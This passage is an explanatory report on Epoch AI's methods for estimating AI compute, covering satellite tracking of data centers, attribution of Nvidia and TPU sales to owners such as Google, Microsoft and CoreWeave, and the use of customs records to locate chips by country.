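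Outsiders can't check the Chinese entries. Epoch AI, which maintained the dataset, removed their names and links from the public version and rounded their numbers to one significant figure, so an entry of 20,000 chips could mean anything from 15,000 to 25,000. It did this to protect its sources, because Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports had since been censored or replaced with malware.

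### Epoch AI's database of data centers

Epoch AI has retired this dataset, which it had renamed *GPU clusters*, and directs readers to its database of AI data centers. The new database has fewer sites but much more detail on each, including a dated construction history. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the database began with 13 large American sites, which had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide at the time. By November 30, 2026, it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates these sites have 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

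Researchers find sites through news reports, company statements, other databases and sometimes luck. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for cleared land and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

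From above, an AI data center can look like a warehouse, but it has large cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the power of each.

### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At one building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow in a permit document implies almost exactly the same figure. Dividing that capacity by a factor that accounts for heat from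 other equipment gives the IT power.

To convert IT power into chips, Epoch AI uses the formula:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead factor covers the rest of the computing equipment and is about 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 racks. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and 1,200-watt chips would have about 48,000 chips, or roughly 120,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e per chip. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

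Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For compute, *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) gives a factor of 1.3 for the record-holding sites, which researchers have studied most closely, and 1.5 for the others. Some errors are larger, as when the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and their model produced an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

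Researchers could compare several kinds of evidence for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records 121 chillers in an image from September 2025, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing describes a first group of about 110,000 GB200 chips drawing 210 megawatts, then 110,000 GB300s and at least 220,000 more. At about 2.5 H100e each, these 440,000 chips come to 1.1 million H100e, and the cooling and gas turbines visible in June 2026 were roughly enough to run them.

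Many sites have no such filing. At Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, researchers judged that buildings were running because satellite images showed the colored smears that spinning fan blades leave. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also cites parked cars as evidence for one building.

An estimate of a data center's power can be accurate even when the estimate of its compute is wrong. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a November 2026 revision cut the estimated compute at Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, but cut the estimated power by only 1%. The earlier compute estimate was based on about 100,000 Ascend 910C chips. The new one is based on fewer than 23,000, along with other Ascend models and Nvidia H20s, which do little arithmetic for the electricity they use.

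Heim and Pilz, two of the four researchers behind the 2025 dataset, had argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's project, accepts that the images can't show chips but defends them as a check on construction and approximate capacity. Its two case studies, a site in the United Arab Emirates and Colossus in Memphis, found inconsistencies between company announcements and the satellite images. The Omaha result supports this defense on power, but the Wuhu revision suggests that Heim and Pilz were right to worry about chip types.

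### How much the database covers

Published figures for the database's coverage are not always consistent. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that in July 2026 the database covered more than 60 sites in operation or under construction, with about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. If 12 million were 27%, the world's deployed total would be about 44 million H100e, more than twice the 20.2 million that Cottier gives for the end of March.

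Epoch AI's site-by-site table from June suggests that unfinished buildings account for little of the mismatch. Capacity listed as running or due to open by the end of July adds up to a little over 9 million H100e, and including every planned expansion through early 2028 raises the total to about 29 million. The 12 million figure covers a few more sites and is much closer to 9 million than to 29 million, so most of that capacity was probably already running.

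The 27% figure is more likely to be out of date. It nearly matches Cottier's coverage estimate of 26% for the end of March, when the database had 5.2 million operational H100e. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44%, with 86 sites. If 12 million H100e was 44% of the total, about 27 million were operating worldwide, which is plausible for July.

Even with its broader coverage, the database overrepresents companies with large, new sites. It mainly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later, and American sites generally need about 100 megawatts of planned IT power to be included. It will therefore cover a company that recently built two giant campuses almost fully, but not one with dozens of older or smaller sites. Coverage of China also remains weak. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese and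 attributes this to the limits of what researchers can verify from public sources.

### The largest sites

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked these five data centers highest by compute:

| Site | Chip owner | Known users | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
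| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute, because Amazon's Trainium chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest ones. The ranking can change within days. On November 27, Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100e, ranked New Carlisle first by power, and did not have Prometheus among the top five by compute.

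Colossus 2 has about 8% of the IT power in the database. If the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, the site has about 3.7% of the world total, or slightly more because its chips are newer than average, so 4% is a fair estimate. Uncertainty about the database's coverage alone gives a range of about 2.5% to 6.5%. The five sites together have about 13% of the world total, and each has a different owner.

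The largest site's share of the world's AI compute has not grown much. Cottier found that the record for compute at a single data center has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since August 2024, roughly as fast as the world's total. New Carlisle held the record at the end of 2025 with 470,000 H100e, about 3% of the compute running worldwide at the time. The increase in the largest site's share from 3% to 4% is well within the error of the estimates.

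Epoch AI's projections for individual sites have a mixed record. In June it correctly expected Abilene to reach a million H100e by November. It also expected Prometheus to reach a million by October, but the site was still at 770,000 at the end of November. In October, Epoch AI cut the projected capacity of a campus that the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e.

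Google, the largest owner of AI compute, has no site in the top five. Epoch AI's June table lists 17 Google data centers, and none of those running had more than about 310,000 H100e. SpaceXAI has the largest site in the world, but its Colossus 1 and 2 together have about 1.75 million H100e, roughly a third of what Google owned at the end of 2025.

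## Dividing chip sales among the companies that own them

Google's total of about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 comes from chip sales rather than from a list of sites. Epoch AI uses mostly company accounts to estimate how many AI chips each designer has sold, and publishes the results in its AI Chip Sales explorer. Its *AI Chip Owners*, launched in April 2026, divides those sales among the buyers. This top-down method includes chips at hidden sites, but the division is its weak point because few buyers disclose their purchases.

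### From revenue to chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but not the number of chips it sold. To estimate that number, Epoch AI first subtracts revenue from software and cloud services, which makes up 1% to 5% of the total. It then splits the rest among chip models, guided by what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each model's revenue by an average price taken from press and analyst reports.

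In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion, or about $99 billion without software and cloud services. The Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) brought in around 80% of that, or $79 billion. At an average price of $28,200, this comes to roughly 2.8 million chips. Epoch AI's full model, which works quarter by quarter, gives about 2.7 million for 2024.

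The price is the least certain input. Epoch AI's range for 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000 per chip, which alone allows anything from 2.5 to 3.2 million chips. To combine this with other uncertainties, Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing the price, the revenue split and the other uncertain inputs at random from ranges it considers plausible. The middle result is the median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's January 2026 simulation gave a median of 791,000 Hopper chips and a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000. The interval depends on the chosen ranges and doesn't account for errors that nobody anticipated.

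Google has no sales revenue from the TPUs it keeps, so Epoch AI looks at what Google pays Broadcom, which handles their physical design and production. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Around 65% of that came from custom processors, and Google accounted for about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, so with a 60% margin it would sell for $5,000 ÷ 0.4, or $12,500, close to the model's median of $12,000. The smaller TPUv6e costs Google about $4,100.

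The assumed mix of TPU models has a large effect on the result because the models differ so much. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data records a revision in January, after experts advised that Google switches to new models faster than the researchers had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing capacity by 36%.

For the other designers, the quality of the evidence varies. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. AMD has said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it doesn't regularly report their revenue separately from that of its ordinary processors. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates.

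Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If a Blackwell chip is worth 2.5 H100e, the model's total is about 10.7 million H100e, about 7% below Huang's 11.5 million. The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems. According to Epoch AI, the researchers found a bug that had made their prices too high. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it started.

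### Splitting Nvidia's sales among the hyperscalers

Nvidia doesn't publish how much Microsoft or Meta buys, but it tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers as a group. For most of 2025, it put the share from "large cloud service providers" at about 50%. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said "hyperscalers" made up slightly over 50%, and its chief financial officer explained that the term meant the top five customers. The later figure includes Meta, which buys more than a tenth of Nvidia's data center products, so the hyperscalers' share had fallen even though the two figures are similar.

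To divide the group's purchases, Epoch AI uses estimates by analysts at Bloomberg and by the research firm Omdia:

| Company | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia: Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: same share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
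| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | – | 125,000 | 5% | 7–8% |

Bloomberg's percentages are lower partly because they are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming chips. Data center sales made up about 88% of that revenue in 2024, so a buyer that accounted for 19% of total revenue accounted for between 21% and 22% of data center revenue. Bloomberg and Omdia agree that Microsoft bought about twice as much as Meta and that Amazon bought somewhat more than Google.

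Epoch AI had no analyst breakdown for 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute as in 2024. It adjusted the 2024 shares to fit Nvidia's disclosures and the hyperscalers' capital spending. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle together had about 42% in 2024, and Nvidia was now reporting about 50% for the same four companies, so at least one of them had gained. Oracle was an obvious candidate because its capital spending had risen from $11 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in the four quarters through November 2025. Epoch AI raised Oracle's share and added about two percentage points each to Amazon's and Google's.

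They also moved one percentage point from Google to Amazon because the latest Bloomberg estimate put Amazon ahead. Those steps would leave Amazon two points above Google, but the methodology's summary gives about 9% for both. The evidence is too weak to tell which company bought more from Nvidia.

Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share because of Meta's capital spending. By the 2024 estimates, about 30% of that spending went to Nvidia. Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 was close to $200 billion, so an 11% share would be $22 billion, or about 31% of Meta's $72 billion in capital spending. In Epoch AI's quarterly calculation, the ratio falls slightly in 2025, which seems wrong for a company whose spending was growing mainly because of AI. A 13% share would be $26 billion, or 36%. However, when Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got shares of about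 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Both are below the shares it adopted, so the case for raising Meta's is not strong.

Capital spending is a weaker guide to how much Google and Amazon spend on Nvidia chips, because both buy large numbers of their own chips and Amazon also builds warehouses. The best evidence for them is a January 2025 report by The Information that each had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. An order of that size would be about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue for the year, although buyers cancelled or delayed some of these orders when the racks overheated.

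Oracle's share of 7% to 8% seems consistent with the amount of compute at Abilene. That share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025, and about 250,000 H100e were in place at Abilene by September. Abilene is Oracle's largest project and serves its largest cloud customer, so it could plausibly account for about half of those purchases. A Financial Times report that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 chips for Abilene is much less plausible, because that would be $100,000 per chip, while a GB200 usually costs less than $50,000, including its share of the rack and networking.

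### Correcting for bulk discounts

A company that accounts for 21% of Nvidia's revenue gets more than 21% of the chips if it pays less per chip than the average buyer. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for servers than neoclouds do. Epoch AI uses a formula to correct for this price difference.

Let p be the full price, d the discount and h the share of chips that hyperscalers buy. Hyperscalers pay p(1 − d) and everyone else pays p, so the average price is:

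h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − hd)

Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by the average price gives too few chips, because the hyperscaler actually paid p(1 − d). The estimate has to be multiplied by the ratio of the two prices:

correction = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

If the full price is $40,000 and hyperscalers buy half of all chips at a 10% discount, they pay $36,000 per chip and the average price is $38,000. A hyperscaler that spends $36 billion gets a million chips, but dividing its spending by the average price gives only 947,000. Multiplying that estimate by 38 ÷ 36, or 1.056, corrects it. With a 5% discount, the correction factor is 1.026.

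Epoch AI uses the hyperscalers' share of revenue for h, though h should strictly be their share of chips. The difference is tiny. If hyperscalers account for half of revenue and get 10% off, they receive 52.6% of the chips, and the exact correction is 1.053. For Microsoft, the adjustment raises a 21% share of revenue to about 22% of chips, so the discount matters much less than the uncertainty in the 21% figure.

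### CoreWeave, the best-documented owner

As a listed company with little other business, CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has to publish much more about its fleet than a hyperscaler does. Epoch AI builds its estimate from these figures:

| End of year | GPUs | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |
| 2025 | not disclosed | 850 MW |

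CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Nearly all of the GPUs must have been H100s or H200s, because Nvidia had hardly begun to sell Blackwell chips. Slightly more than half of the 1,472 watts goes to equipment other than the GPU. The server specifications give almost the same figure, 1,454 watts, which is one GPU's 1,275-watt share of a server plus 14% for equipment outside the server.

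For 2023, the researchers assume that CoreWeave retired half of its older chips, which freed 5 megawatts. This brought the power available for new chips to 65 megawatts, enough for about 44,200 H100s at 1,472 watts each. Adding the 2024 purchases and the remaining older chips gives a total of about 249,000 GPUs.

In 2025, CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which grew by 60, 50, 120 and 260 megawatts in successive quarters. To convert megawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought Nvidia's models in the same proportions as other customers outside China. It also assumes that the lag between buying and installing chips was about a quarter in the first half of the year and fell to five weeks by the end. Epoch shortened the lag because storing a full quarter's worth of chips would have tied up billions of dollars. It allows 2,080 watts for each B200 and 2,258 for each B300,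 including other equipment. On these assumptions, Epoch estimates that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs, bringing its fleet to 497,000, or 781,000 H100e (90% interval 758,000 to 805,000).

This interval is too narrow. It allows for errors in Nvidia's overall sales, the lag and the power per chip, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave bought a different mix of chips from everyone else. Even when the power is known exactly, the amount of compute depends heavily on the choice of chip. The 260 megawatts of the last quarter could run 115,000 B300s, equivalent to about 288,000 H100s, or just 177,000 actual H100s, although the real mix was certainly mostly Blackwell.

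Epoch AI made two checks on the estimate of CoreWeave's fleet, the first of which compares it with the company's revenue. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour and is busy 80% of the time earns about $14,000 a year. At that rate, the 249,000 older GPUs would have earned $3.5 billion in 2025. The newer ones, at $3 an hour for the part of the year they were running, bring the total to $4.93 billion, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. However, 70% of the estimated revenue comes from chips whose number CoreWeave had already disclosed. If the estimate of the new chips were 20% too high, it would raise the expected revenue by only 6%, which is too little to notice when the rental price and utilization are also assumptions.

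The other check uses power density. Epoch AI put Abilene at about 510,000 H100e and 590 megawatts in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that density, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would hold 734,000 H100e, only 6% below the main estimate. But CoreWeave's density should be clearly lower than Abilene's, because Abilene has only Blackwell chips, while half of CoreWeave's GPUs are older and do less arithmetic per watt. The March figure for Abilene now looks too low, since Epoch AI's November figures for the site give about 1,240 H100e per megawatt.

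The newer density is more useful if applied only to the 490 megawatts CoreWeave added in 2025, which would hold about 606,000 H100e if all the chips were Blackwells. Adding the 249,000 older GPUs gives 855,000. Some of the chips installed early in 2025 were still Hoppers, so the true total should be lower, and 781,000 is reasonable.

CoreWeave also owned chips it had not yet installed. The researchers expected it to add 145 to 200 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, based on its spending plans, and assumed it had already bought the chips for about 40% of that. Including these chips raises its total to about 852,000 H100e. The methodology lists them as 79,000 GPUs, but that figure is probably in H100e. Forty percent of the expected capacity is about 69 megawatts, enough for only about 31,000 Blackwell chips, which are equivalent to just under 80,000 H100e.

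### Who owns the most

According to Epoch AI, TPUs made up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The other hyperscalers got most of their compute from Nvidia. Rounded totals for the end of 2025 were:

| Owner | H100e | Share of the world total | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | Google, Nvidia |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17% | Nvidia |
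| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% | Nvidia, Amazon |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% | Nvidia, AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% | Nvidia |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | 3% | Nvidia |
| All Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 1 million | 5% | Huawei, Nvidia |
| Everyone else | about 3.5 million | 17% | mostly Nvidia |

Google's first place is fairly secure. At the low end of the TPU interval, it would still have over 4 million H100e, including its Nvidia chips. Without the January revision, which raised estimated TPU compute by 36%, it would have about 4 million. Amazon's lead over Meta is much less certain. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips before Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. An error of 1.1 million chips is equivalent to more than 700,000 H100e, almost three times Amazon's lead over Meta.

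Overlapping intervals can also make a ranking look less certain than it is. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the intervals of two Nvidia customers partly reflect the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. If Nvidia has sold between 10 and 17 million H100e, and Microsoft has 21% of them and Meta 13%, then Microsoft has 2.1 to 3.6 million and Meta has 1.3 to 2.2 million. These ranges overlap slightly, but Microsoft has 1.6 times as much as Meta whatever the total is. The same reasoning doesn't apply when comparing Google with Microsoft, because errors in estimates of TPU sales are mostly separate from errors in estimates of Nvidia's sales.

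The five hyperscalers' rise from 63% of the total in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025 is a revised estimate. Epoch AI first published figures of about 60% and about two-thirds. The difference comes mainly from double counting. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data reports that until April 15, Oracle's Nvidia chips were counted both under Oracle and in the "Other" category, which added about a million H100e to the world total. The five companies had about 14.3 million H100e, which is 67% of the original total of 21.2 million and 71% of the corrected total of 20.2 million.

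The five companies' share of the stock rose eight points, but it can't rise much further unless they buy a larger share of new chips. In March 2024 they owned 63% of a stock of only about 2.5 million H100e, according to the sales table Epoch AI published in January 2026. To reach 71% of 20.2 million, they must have bought about 72% of the compute sold in between, so their share of the stock has almost caught up with their share of new sales.

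It is not yet clear whether they have done so in 2026. Epoch AI updated its sales data on November 24, but its ownership trend stops at the end of 2025 because figures for the first quarter of 2026 were not final when the researchers calculated it. The sales data are mixed. The doubling of TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 should have helped Google, but Nvidia's customers outside the top five were growing faster than the hyperscalers at the start of the year. If the world's stock reaches about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026, as recent growth rates suggest, the chips on which the 71% figure is based will make up less than 40% of it.

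### Owners outside the list and chips outside the count

About a sixth of the world's compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not list separately. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips in this group. Nvidia earned 15% of its data center revenue in 2025 from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects that foreign governments promote but companies mostly own. These projects overlap with the neoclouds. Tesla reported the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training in September 2025. National laboratories and ordinary businesses also own some of this compute.

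This group is unlikely to include an unidentified company as large as Oracle. Such a company would need almost a third of the remainder, and CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that CoreWeave was larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. The group also includes chips that smugglers took to China. Epoch AI assumes that these came from server makers and small Asian cloud companies rather than from the hyperscalers, so moving them to a Chinese category doesn't change the 71%.

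The sales data leave out some designers, including Intel and startups such as Cerebras, and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI believes the missing chips provide less than 10% of the world's compute. If they provided the full 10% and hyperscalers owned none of them, the five companies' share would be 64% instead of 71%. If hyperscalers owned all of them, it would be 74%. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

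The sales data still include retired chips, but this causes a much smaller error. Chips sold in 2022 total only about 280,000 H100e in the January table, so removing all of them would reduce the total at the end of 2025 by 1.4%. Removing every chip sold in 2023 as well would bring the reduction to 8%.

### Chips on their way to an owner

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro. It records the sale when it delivers the chips, and estimates who the final customer will be. Taiwanese customers accounted for around 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest fiscal year, but Nvidia attributed 76% of their data center purchases to final customers in the United States and Europe. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's figures for hyperscalers include these indirect purchases. The assumption is sensible, since hyperscalers could hardly account for half of Nvidia's data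 center revenue through direct purchases alone. But it makes the ownership shares depend partly on Nvidia's estimates of who the final customers are.

The buyer still has to receive and install the server, so a hyperscaler's total in the ownership data may include chips that are in a factory in Taiwan or on a ship. This delay hardly affects shares if it is the same for every company, but it does affect comparisons with SpaceXAI, because Epoch AI estimates that company's fleet from the capacity running at its Memphis data centers, not from sales. If SpaceXAI's fleet grew as fast as the world's stock and the company bought its chips a quarter before they started running, it would have owned roughly 700,000 H100e instead of 550,000 and would still rank seventh.

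The ownership data excludes chips that Nvidia has not delivered. Its inventory at the end of 2025 was worth $21 billion, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Epoch AI has found no sign that Nvidia runs large numbers of its own chips. Nvidia has a cloud service and researchers who train AI models, but it rents capacity from Oracle and neoclouds for at least part of that work.

### When the owner is hard to name

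Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that appears to control them, without applying a strict legal test. It credits all of Colossus 2 to SpaceXAI, for example, although outside investors own part of it. Meta's planned Hyperion data center will also have joint owners. Epoch AI warns against using its figures to value companies' assets. Assigning chips by control is usually better than dividing them among lenders and shareholders for measuring who can decide what the chips do, but it requires a judgment about every complicated deal.

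Anthropic's TPUs are harder to assign. Until the end of 2025, Epoch AI could credit every TPU to Google, which either used it or rented it out. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic then ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips directly from Broadcom. SemiAnalysis' *TPU InferenceX Full Steam* puts Anthropic's total commitment at over a million TPUs, of which it is buying more than 400,000 and renting more than 600,000 from Google's cloud, so Google still owns the rented ones.

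Broadcom planned to deliver 1 gigawatt of TPUs to Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips at 1,700 watts each. Those chips would equal almost 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Even 400,000 chips would equal over 900,000 H100e. Deliveries were well under way by September 2026. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, as saying that shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were increasing.

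These sales also make it harder to calculate TPU numbers from Broadcom's revenue. Dividing Anthropic's $21 billion order by the $12,000 that Google pays per chip gives 1.75 million TPUs, about three times the 600,000 in a gigawatt. The order probably includes complete racks and networking, or extends beyond the first gigawatt. An analyst who applied Google's price to all of Broadcom's TPU revenue could therefore overstate the number of chips sold in 2026 and attribute too many of them to Google.

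The chips could also belong to the investors who finance them. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are working with Broadcom to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion, for Anthropic's gigawatt, closed in June. If investors end up with legal title, the chips would count as a finance company's under a strict definition of ownership, but probably still as Anthropic's under Epoch AI's looser one. More cases are coming, as OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs and Oracle has begun to offer them to its cloud customers, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

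### How much other evidence there is

Outside evidence supports the estimates of chips sold better than the estimates of each owner's share. Nvidia and Amazon have disclosed how many of their main chips they had shipped or deployed, and audited revenue limits how wrong the Nvidia estimate can be. Google has published nothing similar about TPUs, so the estimate of its lead depends on Broadcom's revenue, an estimated price and an estimated mix of models.

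Epoch AI built its estimate of each company's share from Bloomberg's and Omdia's figures, which make up most of the outside evidence, so neither source can confirm the result. Bloomberg and Omdia worked separately, and their agreement on Microsoft is encouraging. However, Omdia's total for Nvidia's 2024 sales is well below Epoch AI's, perhaps because it covered only part of the year. Only Meta gave a figure of its own. It said in January 2024 that it planned to buy about 340,000 Hopper chips that year, which would be 12.5% of the 2.7 million that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 11% for Meta's 2024 share, though Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan.

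AMD's customers are even harder to identify. Epoch AI relies on Omdia's estimate that Meta bought about half of the units of AMD's main AI chip sold in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. It extends those shares to 2025, with an interval of 30% to 60% for Meta. AMD sells far fewer chips than Nvidia, so an error in these shares would change Meta's total but have little effect on the hyperscalers' combined share.

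Other firms also track the market. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia GPUs by owner or operator and separates those already deployed from those being installed or only announced. Like Epoch AI, it doesn't count rented chips a second time under the tenant. But these charts cover only Nvidia, so they can't be used to check Google's lead. Counterpoint Research's *Global Cloud AI CPU, GPU and Compute ASIC Tracker, July 2026* (2026) covers shipments and prices for both Nvidia's chips and the hyperscalers' own, but it is a commercial product. SemiAnalysis also has a detailed model of TPU shipments, including Anthropic's.

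Epoch AI says its work is no substitute for such proprietary research. But anyone can inspect its data and code, which is how the double counting of Oracle's chips and the overestimate of Amazon's became public. For now, the 71% share and the ranking of owners across all types of chip depend on this one institute's model, and the model's most important inputs for 2025 are adjustments its researchers made by judgment.

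## Working out which countries the chips are in

Epoch AI's ownership data don't show where the chips are. The best evidence on location comes from customs records, which analysts use to follow chips from Taiwan to the countries that import them. Epoch AI estimates from these records that about 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### Why Nvidia's revenue by country misleads

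Nvidia's published revenue by country is not a reliable guide to where its chips are. Taiwanese customers account for 20% of revenue, but most of that is for servers that end up elsewhere. Nvidia attributes 76% of its data center revenue from these customers to final customers in the United States and Europe. If all of the Taiwanese revenue was for data center products, that 76% is a little over 15 percentage points of Nvidia's total revenue, which leaves less than 5 points for Taiwan and everywhere else.

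Even the corrected figures don't show which countries the chips are in, because they combine the United States with Europe and are based on who the customer is rather than where the chips are installed. A server that Foxconn builds for Microsoft has an American final customer even if Microsoft installs it in Sweden. Nvidia's revenue also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

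Billing addresses are a worse guide than headquarters. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue to Singapore but shipped less than 2% there, because many customers handle their invoices through offices in Singapore.

### Following chips out of Taiwan

After TSMC makes the processor for an AI chip, it attaches stacks of high-bandwidth memory and, in many designs, joins several pieces of processor together, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks CoWoS, TSMC's version of this step, which the leading designers use for their high-end AI chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so most of the world's supply has to leave the island before anyone can use it, whether Nvidia, Google or Amazon designed it.

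Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz used this bottleneck to build Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes it as an open database that combines global customs data with data on domestic production. The underlying accounting is simple:

compute added in a country = imports − re-exports + domestic production

Each term is hard to measure. Customs offices classify goods using international six-digit codes, none of which covers AI chips alone. Code 8542.31, for processors and controllers, sounds most suitable. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses it as a proxy for AI chips and finds $304 billion of imports in 2023. Hong Kong accounted for 20%, mainland China for 17% and the United States for only 5%.

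Those shares are almost useless for locating AI chips, because the code also includes the processors in phones, laptops and cars. The trade it covers was worth far more than the AI chip industry was earning. More than a year later, Nvidia's annual revenue from AI computing hardware was still only about $102 billion. Many of the processors go to factories in China that put them into other products. The United States tends to import chips that are already inside finished goods, which is why it reports only about 3% of the world's semiconductor imports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025).

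AI chips usually cross the border in servers or on circuit boards, so the trade codes for computers are more useful. The Federal Reserve (2026) tracks AI hardware with three of these codes, covering servers, graphics cards and parts, but they also include ordinary computers. World imports under the three codes were already about $24 billion in January 2022, before Nvidia had released the H100. Counting all of that as AI hardware would greatly overstate how many AI chips existed at the time.

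The United States and Taiwan also classify some of the same goods differently, so a shipment may leave Taiwan under one code and enter the United States under another. Anyone who follows a single code will find exports that seem to have no matching imports. Adding the related codes together avoids this, but the total then includes more ordinary equipment.

### From dollars to H100e

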